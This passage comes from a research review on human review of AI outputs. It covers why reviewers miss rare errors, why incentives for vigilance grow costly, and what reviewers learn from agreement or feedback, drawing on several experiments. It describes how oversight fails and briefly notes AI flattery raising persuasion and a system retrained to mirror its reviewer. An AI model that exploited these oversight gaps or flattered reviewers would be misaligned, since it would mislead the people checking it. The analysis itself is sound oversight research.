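| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

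The two calculated rows are derived from the rates of correct judgements and accepted answers, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that the group with AI explanations did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly everything are right about nearly all the correct answers. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would probably choose the AI explanations, since reviewers were also fastest with them.

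If participants judged the system's reliability by the share of its answers they accepted, those who read AI explanations would put it at 86.5%, when it was really 70%. Those who read the whole article would put it at 71.5%, which is close only because the errors they missed and the correct answers they rejected almost cancelled out. The trust ratings fit this pattern. The group that missed the most errors trusted the AI most, and across all participants, those who accepted more answers tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.57).

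Irons and colleagues suggest that participants who accepted more answers inferred that the system was more accurate, and that this trust may have made them less critical. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show which came first. A fluent explanation might also have raised trust and acceptance directly.

### When errors are rare

A quarter or more of the outputs in these experiments were wrong. A good deployed system errs much less often, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which is known as the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they say they have found something.

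It can be sensible to want stronger evidence when errors are rare. Suppose that half of all wrong figures look slightly odd to the clerk, and so do 5% of correct ones. If 30% of figures are wrong, an odd-looking figure has an 81% chance of being wrong, and she should trace it. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 9%, and she might reasonably let it through when she is in a hurry. But if she always did this and never traced figures that looked normal, she would catch no errors, and the system would look perfect to her. Checking an annual report is different from searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size in her work as in visual search.

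People may also put less effort into checking a system because they know it is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can accept an AI's verdict on a job applicant or make the effort to examine the application and find the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than ten percentage points. The recruiter then examines an application only if, given the AI's verdict, the chance that the applicant is good enough is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer applications in that range, so the recruiter examines fewer and misses the AI's occasional confident mistakes. Joint accuracy in the model is therefore lowest when the AI is somewhere between useless, in which case the recruiter would examine everything, and perfect, in which case there would be no mistakes to miss.

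To test this, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They read 44 applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and he checked their answers against real test scores. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had a perfect AI or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the scored part.

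Recruiters with the 85% system followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system. They were also less accurate on a score that combined their decisions with their confidence, but the difference was not significant for the decisions alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better system, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none.

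Collins also points out that the better system would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted everything it recommended. To finish at 74%, they must have overruled correct advice in at least a tenth of cases, so inattention was not their main problem. He adds that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters read that the better system had made "a few" mistakes and the worse one "some", which may have influenced them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people spend less time checking a system they believe to be better. It is weaker evidence that they catch a smaller share of its errors, because the overall scores also reflect the correct advice they rejected.

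### Why vigilance becomes expensive

An employer could try to restore the lost attention with financial incentives. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, argue that this becomes more expensive as systems improve, according to a summary of their research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a version of the problem mathematically.

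The AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort costs her more but gives her a better chance, q, of catching an error. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − q). Suppose the firm cannot observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus B for each final output that proves correct. Her expected reward for one output is then

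B × (1 − p(1 − q)) − cost of effort

If careful checking costs her k and raises her catch rate from q₀ to q₁, her expected bonus rises by B × p × (q₁ − q₀). She will check carefully only if this is at least k, so the firm has to offer

B ≥ k / (p × (q₁ − q₀))

Suppose tracing a figure costs the clerk a dollar's worth of time and raises her catch rate from 10% to 90%. If the system errs on 10% of figures, the bonus for each correct figure must be at least $12.50 to make tracing worthwhile. The minimum rises to $125 at a 1% error rate and $1,250 at 0.1%. Because the system is nearly always right, she would collect the bonus on almost every figure whether she checked it or not, so at a 1% error rate the firm would pay about $125 per figure for a dollar's worth of work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that whenever pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining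 any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

The firm could instead pay a flat wage and fine the clerk $125 for each error she lets through. This would give her the same incentive for much less money, but few people would take a job in which one missed footnote costs half a day's pay. The firm could also pay her a dollar each time she opens the report. The cost per figure would then not change as the system improved, although the cost per caught error would still rise. But paying for visible activity can encourage the generic checking that failed to expose the defects in the programming study. All these schemes except payment by activity require somebody to find out which final outputs were wrong.

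According to the Wharton summary, firms facing these costs may delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. According to the same summary, oversight costs less when people can tell where a system is likely to fail. Suppose the clerk's system errs on 1% of figures, and all the errors are in the tenth of reports that print the current year on the right. In those reports it errs on 10% of figures, so a bonus of $12.50 is enough there and she can skip the other reports. But she has to know the pattern first, and if nobody tells her, she can learn it only from errors that she or somebody else has noticed.

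A reviewer who meets few errors may also lose the skill to recognise them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who gains skill by dealing with the AI's failures and loses it by working without real engagement. To stop the worker's skill from declining, the share of work done with full engagement must be at least

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast dealing with failures builds skill, and γ is how fast skill decays. If γ is a tenth of φ, the worker must engage fully with half the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and with 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Real values of φ and γ are hard to know, so the direction of the result matters more than the percentages. The basic model assumes that only failures teach anything, but the result holds as long as checking a correct output teaches less than diagnosing a failure.

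### When reviewers do catch errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies too much for a single figure to describe human review. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the study of extracted answers, the kind of supporting information had no significant effect on accuracy for simple facts, such as where a study took place. The AI explanations lowered accuracy on lists and summaries, which take more work to check.

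People also did better when something had put them on guard. Participants in the programming study fixed 50% of silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more participants recognised the defect. Some of that gain may have come from practice.

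Professional reviewers might do better than these participants. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes", and crowd workers who spend seventeen minutes checking wildlife articles have less reason to care than a clerk whose mistakes will lead customers to complain to their employer. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were paid and worked over several weeks, but on subjects chosen to be outside most people's knowledge. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were doing something close to their normal job, but only for an hour, and they had to judge mathematical ability from a CV, which even a careful reviewer can't do reliably.

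Other differences probably make the experiments overstate how often reviewers notice errors. Participants encountered errors often and worked for short periods, and some became suspicious. After learning they had failed a task, one programmer began to think "there might be a trap in the questions". The clerk's system may produce a hundred figures without an error, and she has to keep checking for months.

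Measuring the clerk's catch rate under those conditions would be slow. If 1% of figures are wrong, an auditor has to trace about 10,000 figures to find 100 errors, which takes about 333 hours at two minutes each. Planting known errors is quicker, but if the auditor plants enough of them, errors are no longer rare, and the clerk may catch a larger share of them than she normally would.

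## What do reviewers learn when nobody tells them which outputs were wrong?

When the clerk judges whether a lawsuit could ruin a company, nobody tells her afterwards whether the system's answer was right, but she can notice how often its answers match hers.

People seem to use agreement as a substitute for feedback. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. This habit is reasonable if their confident answers are usually right, but useless if those answers are wrong half the time. That was roughly the situation of participants in the best-known recent experiments on the subject.

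### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

In each of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues first gave participants about thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. For example, participants had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text chats of up to five minutes each.

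The adviser was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in. The researchers told participants the correct answer after each conversation in some conditions but not in others.

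The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | | 48% |
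| 3: AI's answer only | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3: AI's answer only | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

When participants saw the correct answers, the AI's record strongly affected how often it persuaded them. When they didn't, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right all four times. In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people slightly more often than the always-right one when there was no feedback (48% to 38%), but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance.

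The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so something other than feedback might explain the difference in their results. The third experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to the conditions. It also changed the fifth question from one the participant felt unsure about to the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Everyone who gave in therefore abandoned a correct answer, so the 67% measures how often a good record can mislead people.

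In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers afterwards. A perfect record raised participants' ratings of the AI's reliability but not of the human advisers' reliability, even though participants thought that AI and human advisers with perfect records had made errors about equally often. Human advisers often gave bad reasons for correct answers, which may explain why a perfect record didn't raise their ratings.

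Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. When the AI disagreed with a participant in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before it had any record, it won 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human, which left little room for an increase. But comparing the first conversations with the last is slightly biased against finding that trust grows, because the AI was usually right in the first and wrong half the time in the last. When the researchers compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised the share of disagreements it won from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and a variant of it was not statistically significant.

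### Could agreement have revealed the bad assistant?

Participants who got no feedback talked to an assistant that was wrong four times out of four, and they trusted it no less afterward. This is inference neglect only if they had evidence that the assistant was wrong.

Participants could not have got this evidence by counting how often the assistant agreed with them. For each participant, the researchers chose two early questions from those she had answered correctly with the most confidence, and two from those she had answered wrongly with the most confidence. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with her on the first two and disagreed on the other two, while an assistant that was always wrong did the reverse. She saw two agreements and two disagreements in either case, and the researchers kept the same balance for the assistant that was right half the time.

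Her confidence could not have helped her much either, because she felt sure of all four answers. In the second experiment, average confidence on the early questions was 93%. The record she saw was about equally probable with a perfect assistant and a useless one (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so an ideal reasoner who counted agreements would have trusted both equally.

The cleanest test is the condition in which participants saw only the AI's answer, with no argument and no feedback. They could judge the assistant only by whether its answers agreed with their own, and they followed the always-right assistant 19% of the time and the always-wrong one 16% of the time. People who reasoned perfectly would also have treated the two alike.

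Participants' trust in the assistant may have been reasonable in every condition, because four questions are not much evidence about its accuracy. They agreed with it half the time, and at that rate the formula for estimating a system's accuracy from agreement gives 50%, whatever the reviewer believes about her own accuracy (unless she thinks she is guessing too). So participants who were sure of their answers had some reason to think that the assistant was guessing, even when it was always right. But suppose a participant thinks she gets 90% of such questions right, and is deciding whether the assistant also gets 90% right or merely guesses. Two agreements and two disagreements are about three times as likely if it guesses. If she started with odds of nine to one that it gets 90% right, which is not an unreasonable view of a modern chatbot, she should still be about 76% sure that it does.

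In the second experiment, she also had reason to follow even a mediocre adviser, because her confidence in her own answer to the fifth question was low (23% on average).

Jones and colleagues say that fixing the agreement rate may have stopped participants from learning. But letting it vary would not have helped much, because they had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Participants answered only 49% correctly in the first two experiments, and across the experiments, even answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. For these high-confidence answers, an assistant that is always right would agree with the participant 55% of the time, and one that is always wrong would agree 45% of the time. If an assistant agreed with a participant on all four questions, this would favour the perfect assistant by only 2.2 to 1. The participant would need about 150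 questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1, and would also have to know how unreliable their own confidence was.

So most of the failure to learn in these experiments comes from missing information. People often ask an AI about something because they don't understand it, and the results are still a useful warning for those cases. They apply less to a radiologist or a data clerk, who is usually right about her own work, so her agreement with a system is some evidence that the system is right.

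### Evidence in the conversations

The conversations gave participants one more source of evidence, because it is harder to argue well for a wrong answer. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with a participant on an early question, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. This gap was already there in the first conversation, so trust built up over the session can't explain it. In the third experiment, the researchers found a similar gap when the assistant had to argue its case, but not when participants saw only its answer.

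Participants who heard the assistant's argument and remained unconvinced could have treated that as evidence that the assistant was unreliable. In the second experiment, participants were about 2.8 times as likely to remain unconvinced with the always-wrong assistant (47% against 17%). Each participant had two disagreements with the assistant, and if these were independent, remaining unconvinced both times was 7.6 times as likely with the always-wrong assistant.

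That is decent evidence, but only about 22% of the people with the always-wrong assistant would have had it. The assistant persuaded the others to adopt its answer at least once, and they had no reason to count an answer they had adopted as an error. Even someone with both pieces of evidence would lean slightly towards trusting the assistant if she had started at nine to one in its favour. With 35 to 50 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected the small overall difference that good reasoning would have produced.

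Some participants seem to have noticed differences in reliability without acting on them. After the second experiment, participants rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each, although they had followed all three equally often. In the third experiment, however, the ratings reflected the assistant's record only when participants had received feedback, so the effect may be fragile.

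Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They find this worrying because it would mean that people can notice an AI's errors without trusting it less until some authority confirms those errors. In this experiment the caution was justified, since nearly half of the participants' most confident answers were wrong. The same caution would be a failing in a reviewer who has the source in front of her.

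### Three bad tables in a row

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers that advantage. In *Bias in the Loop*, they showed 2,784 participants tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with values an AI had extracted. Participants accepted each value or flagged it as wrong, which is very close to the clerk's job. For some participants, the AI's suggestions for the first three tables were all correct, and for others they all contained errors.

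Three wrong tables are stronger evidence than Jones and colleagues' early conversations provided. They are 125 times as likely from a system that errs on 10% of tables as from one that errs on 2%, whereas three correct tables are only 1.3 times as likely from the better system. A participant who noticed all three errors should have become much more suspicious.

Yet the accuracy of the early suggestions had no meaningful effect on performance. Some participants probably missed the early errors. At a catch rate of 30%, about a third would notice none of the three, so a bad start would have looked like a good one to them. Others may have corrected the errors without concluding anything about the system, which would be inference neglect. Or they may have concluded that the system was bad but not changed how they checked, perhaps because they were already checking as carefully as they were willing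 to. A first impression may also fade after a few more tables. We can't tell from performance alone which of these explanations is right.

Some participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task, and those attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured about them. Sceptical people caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. If three bad early tables had made people sceptical in the same way, their performance should have improved. It is therefore less likely that the bad tables made people more suspicious but failed to improve their performance because they also rejected more correct values.

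The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, and sceptics may also be more careful people. But it fits with Jones and colleagues' experiments, where initial trust was high. People's prior beliefs about AI seem to have mattered more than what they could have learned from the first few outputs.

Participants also made fewer corrections, and accepted more wrong values, when they had to type in the right value to flag an error. The same system then looks better in the log of corrections only because corrections take more work. If the clerk's manager makes her fill in a form for each figure she rejects, he may see fewer rejections and mistakenly conclude that the data has improved.

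### 160 faces without an answer

Three tables or four conversations may be too few to learn much from. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment that gave people much more practice. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations.) Each of the 377 participants saw 160 photographs of faces, one at a time. For each face, they estimated how likely the person was to be over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. They never learned anybody's age during the task. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, excluding a few rounds that ran out of time.

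Participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a view they already held strongly. They changed them a lot when the AI contradicted a strong view, and moderately when they had been unsure.

For example, among participants who first put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate was 2.5%. If the AI then said "over 21", the average rose to 31.8%. Participants who started just below 50% changed their estimates by only about eight points after seeing the same answer.

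Bayes' rule gives a very different pattern. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. An estimate of 2.5% should rise to about 7%, and an estimate of 45% should rise to about 69%. This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's. By this standard, participants changed their estimates too much when they had been sure and too little when they had been unsure.

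Responses varied a lot around these averages. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of rounds, and 32 participants never changed one. An average move of 29 points may come from a few people who reversed their view and many who ignored the AI.

The estimates are about faces, so they don't directly show what participants thought of the AI. But they suggest how a reviewer could see many disagreements and learn little from them. When the AI contradicts her firm opinion, one of them must be wrong. If she responds by moving her estimate from 3% to 32%, she partly accepts the AI's answer without deciding which of them was wrong, so she has no clear error to count against either.

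Kovach and colleagues found no sign of learning during the task. The three patterns were as visible in the last eighty rounds as in the first eighty, and the accuracy of participants' estimates showed no significant trend across rounds, either before or after they saw the AI's verdict. Their initial estimates were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of faces, and their revised estimates for 66.2%. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and nearly all participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its verdict.

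Participants even seemed to overlook apparent mistakes. The researchers picked out rounds in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted her, and she changed her estimate by five points or less. In the round after such a disagreement, participants changed their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other rounds. People who generally ignore the AI also have the most disagreements of this kind, which can make it look as if the disagreements reduced trust. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and estimates, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point.

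Participants agreed with the AI on 62.5% of faces, and over 160 rounds they could have formed a fair estimate of that rate. But they couldn't have used it to work out whether they or the AI judged ages better. If one of the two is right 87% of the time and the other 67%, and they err independently, they will agree on about 62.5% of faces, regardless of which one is more accurate. A participant who assumed she was good at judging ages therefore had no reason to conclude that the AI was better.

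The participants' beliefs at the end fit this explanation but don't prove it. Those who had received no information about the AI estimated its accuracy at 67.0% on average, nine points too low. A person who used the agreement rate sensibly and believed she was right 87% of the time would arrive at about that figure, but she could also arrive at it by guessing. Individual estimates were off by 18.4 points on average, so most participants did not have a precise idea of the AI's accuracy. Because the researchers asked only once, they could not tell whether beliefs about the AI had changed during the task.

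The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and that it was better than most people at the task. At the end, these participants put its accuracy at 68.2% on average, hardly higher than the others did. They also revised their estimates of the faces in much the same way as the others.

Knowing her own accuracy would not have let a participant work out the AI's accuracy either. If she had put the true figures into the agreement formula, 62.5% agreement and 61.8% accuracy for herself, she would have calculated that the AI was right 103% of the time, which is impossible. The formula assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent, but if they were, the two would have agreed on only about 56% of faces. They agreed more often because some young people look old, and both she and the AI misjudged them.

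### When agreement is a good guide

The clerk can do better than these participants if she judges the system by the lawsuits on which she feels confident. Suppose she is right about 95% of those and 60% of the others. If her errors and the system's are independent, a system that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 86% of the confident cases, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree on 68%. On the other cases, the two systems will agree with her 58% and 54% of the time, so she would need a very long record to tell them apart. The people in Lu and Yin's experiments used the more informative evidence when they went by agreement on the cases they felt confident about.

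This works only if the clerk's confidence reflects her accuracy, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments it mostly did not. She also learns only how well the system performs on cases she finds clear, and it may do worse on the rest.

Reviewers can learn more from numerical answers than from yes-or-no answers, because they can often recognise a bad number without knowing the right one. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people judged advice about the dates of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Someone who doesn't know that the US Constitution was written in 1787 can still tell that 1450 is far too early, and may find 1778 plausible. Similarly, the clerk can tell that a chain of bakeries doesn't have a revenue of 40 billion, but this doesn't help her with a system whose errors are all plausible.

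An adviser's confidence may also help. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people could distinguish good advisers from bad ones without feedback, apparently because they came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This makes sense if the adviser is more confident when it is right, and if the person and adviser are usually right when they agree. If a language model sounds equally sure of everything, its confidence doesn't help reviewers judge its reliability. Reviewers can also mistake a pleasant manner for reliability. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the odds that the AI would persuade a participant were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it was the cause.

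The agreement heuristic fails worst when the system makes the same errors as the reviewer. Suppose the clerk judges 80% of lawsuits correctly and compares two systems. The first is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers, so it agrees with her on 74% of cases. The second has learned to answer exactly as she does, so it agrees with her on every case but is right only 80% of the time. If she judges by agreement, she will confidently choose the worse system.

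A firm can produce the second system by accident. If the data team retrains the first system on the answers the clerk approved, the system will learn her mistakes along with her knowledge. Its accuracy could fall from 90% towards 80% while her agreement with it rises from 74% towards 100%, so she would think it was improving every month.

A clerk who investigates every disagreement with the system will discover some of her own errors, but she will still underestimate the system's error rate because she has no reason to check the cases on which they agree. Suppose she and the system each err on 20% of cases, and both err on 7%. She will find the system wrong in half of the 26% of cases on which they disagree, and so put its error rate at 13% instead of 20%.

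## Does feedback on which outputs were wrong teach reviewers how reliable the system is?

A reviewer who is told the right answer after every case, including those where she agreed with the system, finds out about the errors they share. She can then estimate the system's reliability by counting how often it was right. She doesn't need to know her own accuracy or assume that her errors are independent of the system's. Few reviewers get feedback this good, and those who do may use it to improve their own answers without learning much about the system.

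### What each kind of feedback reveals

Outcome feedback is information about the correct answer, given after a decision. Reviewers often get less informative feedback. The table shows what the clerk could learn after she accepts a revenue figure or replaces it with her own.

| What she finds out | What it reveals about the system | What it reveals about her |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figure | Whether it was right, and how far out it was | The same about her own figure |
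| Whether the system's figure was right | Whether it was right | Whether she should have accepted it, but not whether her replacement was right |
| Whether her final figure was right | Whether it was right, unless she typed in a wrong figure herself | Whether she was right |
| Her score at the end of the week | Very little, unless she accepted everything | How often she was right, but not on which figures |

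A reviewer who sees only a running count of her correct decisions may still be unable to tell how reliable the system is. Suppose she accepts forty figures and rejects ten, then learns that 45 of her fifty decisions were right. If her five mistakes were all wrong figures that she accepted, the system got 35 figures right, or 70%. If they were all correct figures that she rejected, it got 45 right, or 90%.

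The correct figure is the most useful feedback because it can also show why the system failed. If the clerk learns only that four figures were wrong, she has no reason to connect them. If she sees the correct figures next to the system's, she may notice that the system used last year's figure each time.

Delay makes feedback harder to use. When next year's report reprints this year's revenue, the clerk can finally check the figure she accepted, but by then she has reviewed about 50,000 others. She probably doesn't remember whether she traced it, and the supplier may have replaced the model that produced it.

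Feedback can also be wrong. If the system errs on 1% of figures, and the auditor catches all of those errors but also marks 2% of the correct figures as wrong, about 3% of all figures will be marked wrong. About two-thirds of those will actually be correct. A clerk who believes every mark will think the system errs about three times as often as it does.

### A re-analysis of 74 studies

Most experiments on people working with AI give participants no feedback. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argued that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Participants typically came for a single session, had no practice and made about thirty decisions. Only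 ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers in any condition, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

Berger and colleagues compared studies by their "synergy", which is the performance of the person and AI together minus the performance of whichever does better alone, measured in standard deviations. Synergy averaged −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. The evidence for a difference is weak, because the data were only 2.4 times as probable under statistical models in which feedback affects synergy as under models in which it doesn't.

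The pattern was clearer when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, and the corresponding ratio was 21. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference when the AI gave no explanations. They conclude that explanations help only if feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. This fits the experiment on wildlife articles, where participants got explanations without feedback and accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

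Synergy measures performance, so it is only indirect evidence of what people learned about the AI. A reviewer who learns that the system is better than she is at everything, and so always accepts its answer, has a synergy of zero. Reviewers get above zero only by learning which answers to overrule. The average synergy of 0.30 would mean that people had learned this, but its 95% credible interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero, so they may only have learned to stop overruling a better system.

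None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues could only compare different studies. The ten studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that synergy was positive when people were better than the AI at a task and negative when they were worse. If the ten studies used more tasks at which people are better than the AI, an effect of the tasks would look like an effect of feedback. In a revised version from August 2026, Berger and colleagues kept their estimates but described the relationship between feedback and synergy as correlational.

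Stronger evidence has to come from experiments that randomly assign feedback. Jones and colleagues did this in their third experiment, where feedback made people follow a good assistant much more often than a bad one. A larger experiment also randomly assigned explanations, and its results fit the re-analysis less well.

### Sixteen pictures full of dots

*Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment that Walter ran with Jan Biermann and John Horton on 1,565 American crowd workers. In each of sixteen rounds, participants saw a picture with between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the sixty seconds allowed, and guessed the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They earned more for more accurate guesses.

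The algorithm counted the dots in three small rectangles and scaled up to the whole picture. But all three rectangles were at the edges, and the dots were densest in the middle, so its estimates were too low. The researchers randomly divided 1,263 of the participants into four groups. One group saw the true number of dots after each round, one saw an explanation of the algorithm's method with its rectangles drawn on the picture, one saw both, and one saw neither.

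| | Typical ratio between final guess and algorithm's estimate | Typical ratio between final guess and true number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

A ratio of 2 means the guess was twice or half the other number. The ratios are calculated from the average differences in logarithms that Walter reports, and a minority of absurdly low guesses makes all of them larger.

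Feedback and explanations both led people to rely less on the biased algorithm, but only feedback made their answers more accurate. The two also took effect at different times. According to Walter's fitted trends, typical errors shrank by about 40% from the first round to the last in the group with feedback, and grew by about 31% in the group with neither. The explanation changed how much people relied on the algorithm but did not make them improve from round to round.

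This makes sense because the explanation gave participants, at best, the direction of the algorithm's error. Someone who noticed that the rectangles were all at the edges could work out that the estimate was too low, but not by how much. The explanation also seems to have confused people. Some entered guesses below 100, perhaps because they thought they had to estimate the number of dots inside the rectangles, although Walter could not confirm this. When he excluded these guesses, the group with explanations was still slightly less accurate than the group with neither, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

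Participants who got both feedback and an explanation were no more accurate than those who got neither, and less accurate than those who got feedback alone. In the re-analysis of 74 studies, however, the combination did best. For now, a correlation supports the claim that feedback makes explanations useful, but a randomised experiment is evidence against it. The results may differ because the 74 studies used many kinds of explanation, and one that points to the evidence for a particular answer may be easier to test against feedback than a description of a sampling method.

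### Did feedback teach people about the algorithm?

Participants may have improved because they got better at estimating dots, rather than because they learned how unreliable the algorithm was. Someone who has just been told that a picture contained 1,800 dots can judge whether the next one seems to have more or fewer without having any opinion of the algorithm.

Walter tested this by comparing rounds where the number of dots was close to the previous picture's with rounds where it was not. Feedback reduced typical errors only slightly more in the similar rounds (about 61%) than in the others (about 57%). Knowing the last answer may help in both, since people can also tell that a picture has roughly twice as many dots as the one before.

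Feedback also moved people further from the algorithm's estimate in similar rounds than in the others. (One table in the dissertation is labeled as showing that feedback increased adherence to the algorithm in similar rounds, but its coefficients and Walter's discussion both show a decrease.) The algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the average initial guess in 14 of the 16 rounds when people got neither feedback nor an explanation, but the average initial guess was closer in 14 of 16 when they got feedback alone. So a participant who had become better than the algorithm could sensibly ignore it, whatever she thought its error rate was.

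Walter acknowledges that he measured behaviour and not beliefs, so he can't say whether feedback changed people's opinion of the algorithm, their opinion of themselves or only their starting point for the next guess. The distinction would matter if the algorithm improved, because someone who knew that its estimates had been a third too low would notice the change, but someone who had merely learned to do without it would not.

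The same question affects how to read an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), which focused on participants who got neither aid. In all sixteen rounds, these participants' final guesses were closer on average to the algorithm's estimate than their initial guesses were. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people can't judge the quality of such advice even after using it repeatedly. Economists call such a product a credence good. A common example is a car repair, when the owner can't tell whether it was necessary.

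The experiment shows that experience without feedback didn't reveal the algorithm's bias, which supports the credence-good description. Biermann and colleagues argue that participants could have realised the algorithm was always too low by comparing its estimates with their own guesses, but the experiment is poor evidence that people overlooked something they could have inferred. A participant whose guesses are consistently higher than the algorithm's knows only that one of them is biased. Her guesses also soon stopped being independent evidence, because from the second round onwards participants' initial guesses clustered around the algorithm's previous estimate. They had therefore absorbed part of its error before they compared anything. On average they were right to follow the algorithm, since it was usually closer to the truth than they were.

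The other 302 participants got both feedback and the explanation, but for them the algorithm's estimate was about right in every second round, because the dots filled the picture evenly and the edges were representative. Their final guesses were about 2.4 times as far from the algorithm's estimate in the biased rounds as in the unbiased ones. Walter takes this as a sign that people adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice in each context.

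That may be so, but someone who ignored the algorithm and guessed well would produce the same pattern. Her guesses would be near the truth in every round, so they would be near the algorithm's estimates only in the rounds when the algorithm was accurate. Distance from the algorithm's estimates is therefore an uncertain measure of reliance when people have another source of information, as these participants did with the previous answers.

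On the same biased pictures, people who had also seen the algorithm perform well stayed about 28% closer to its estimate than people who had only seen it perform badly. Walter calls this a spillover of trust. A clerk might similarly trust a system more on lease obligations because of its excellent record on revenue, even after feedback has shown her that it often gets leases wrong. The experiment could not test whether bad advice in some rounds made people distrust good advice in others, because no group saw only good advice.

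### Learning what a confidence score means

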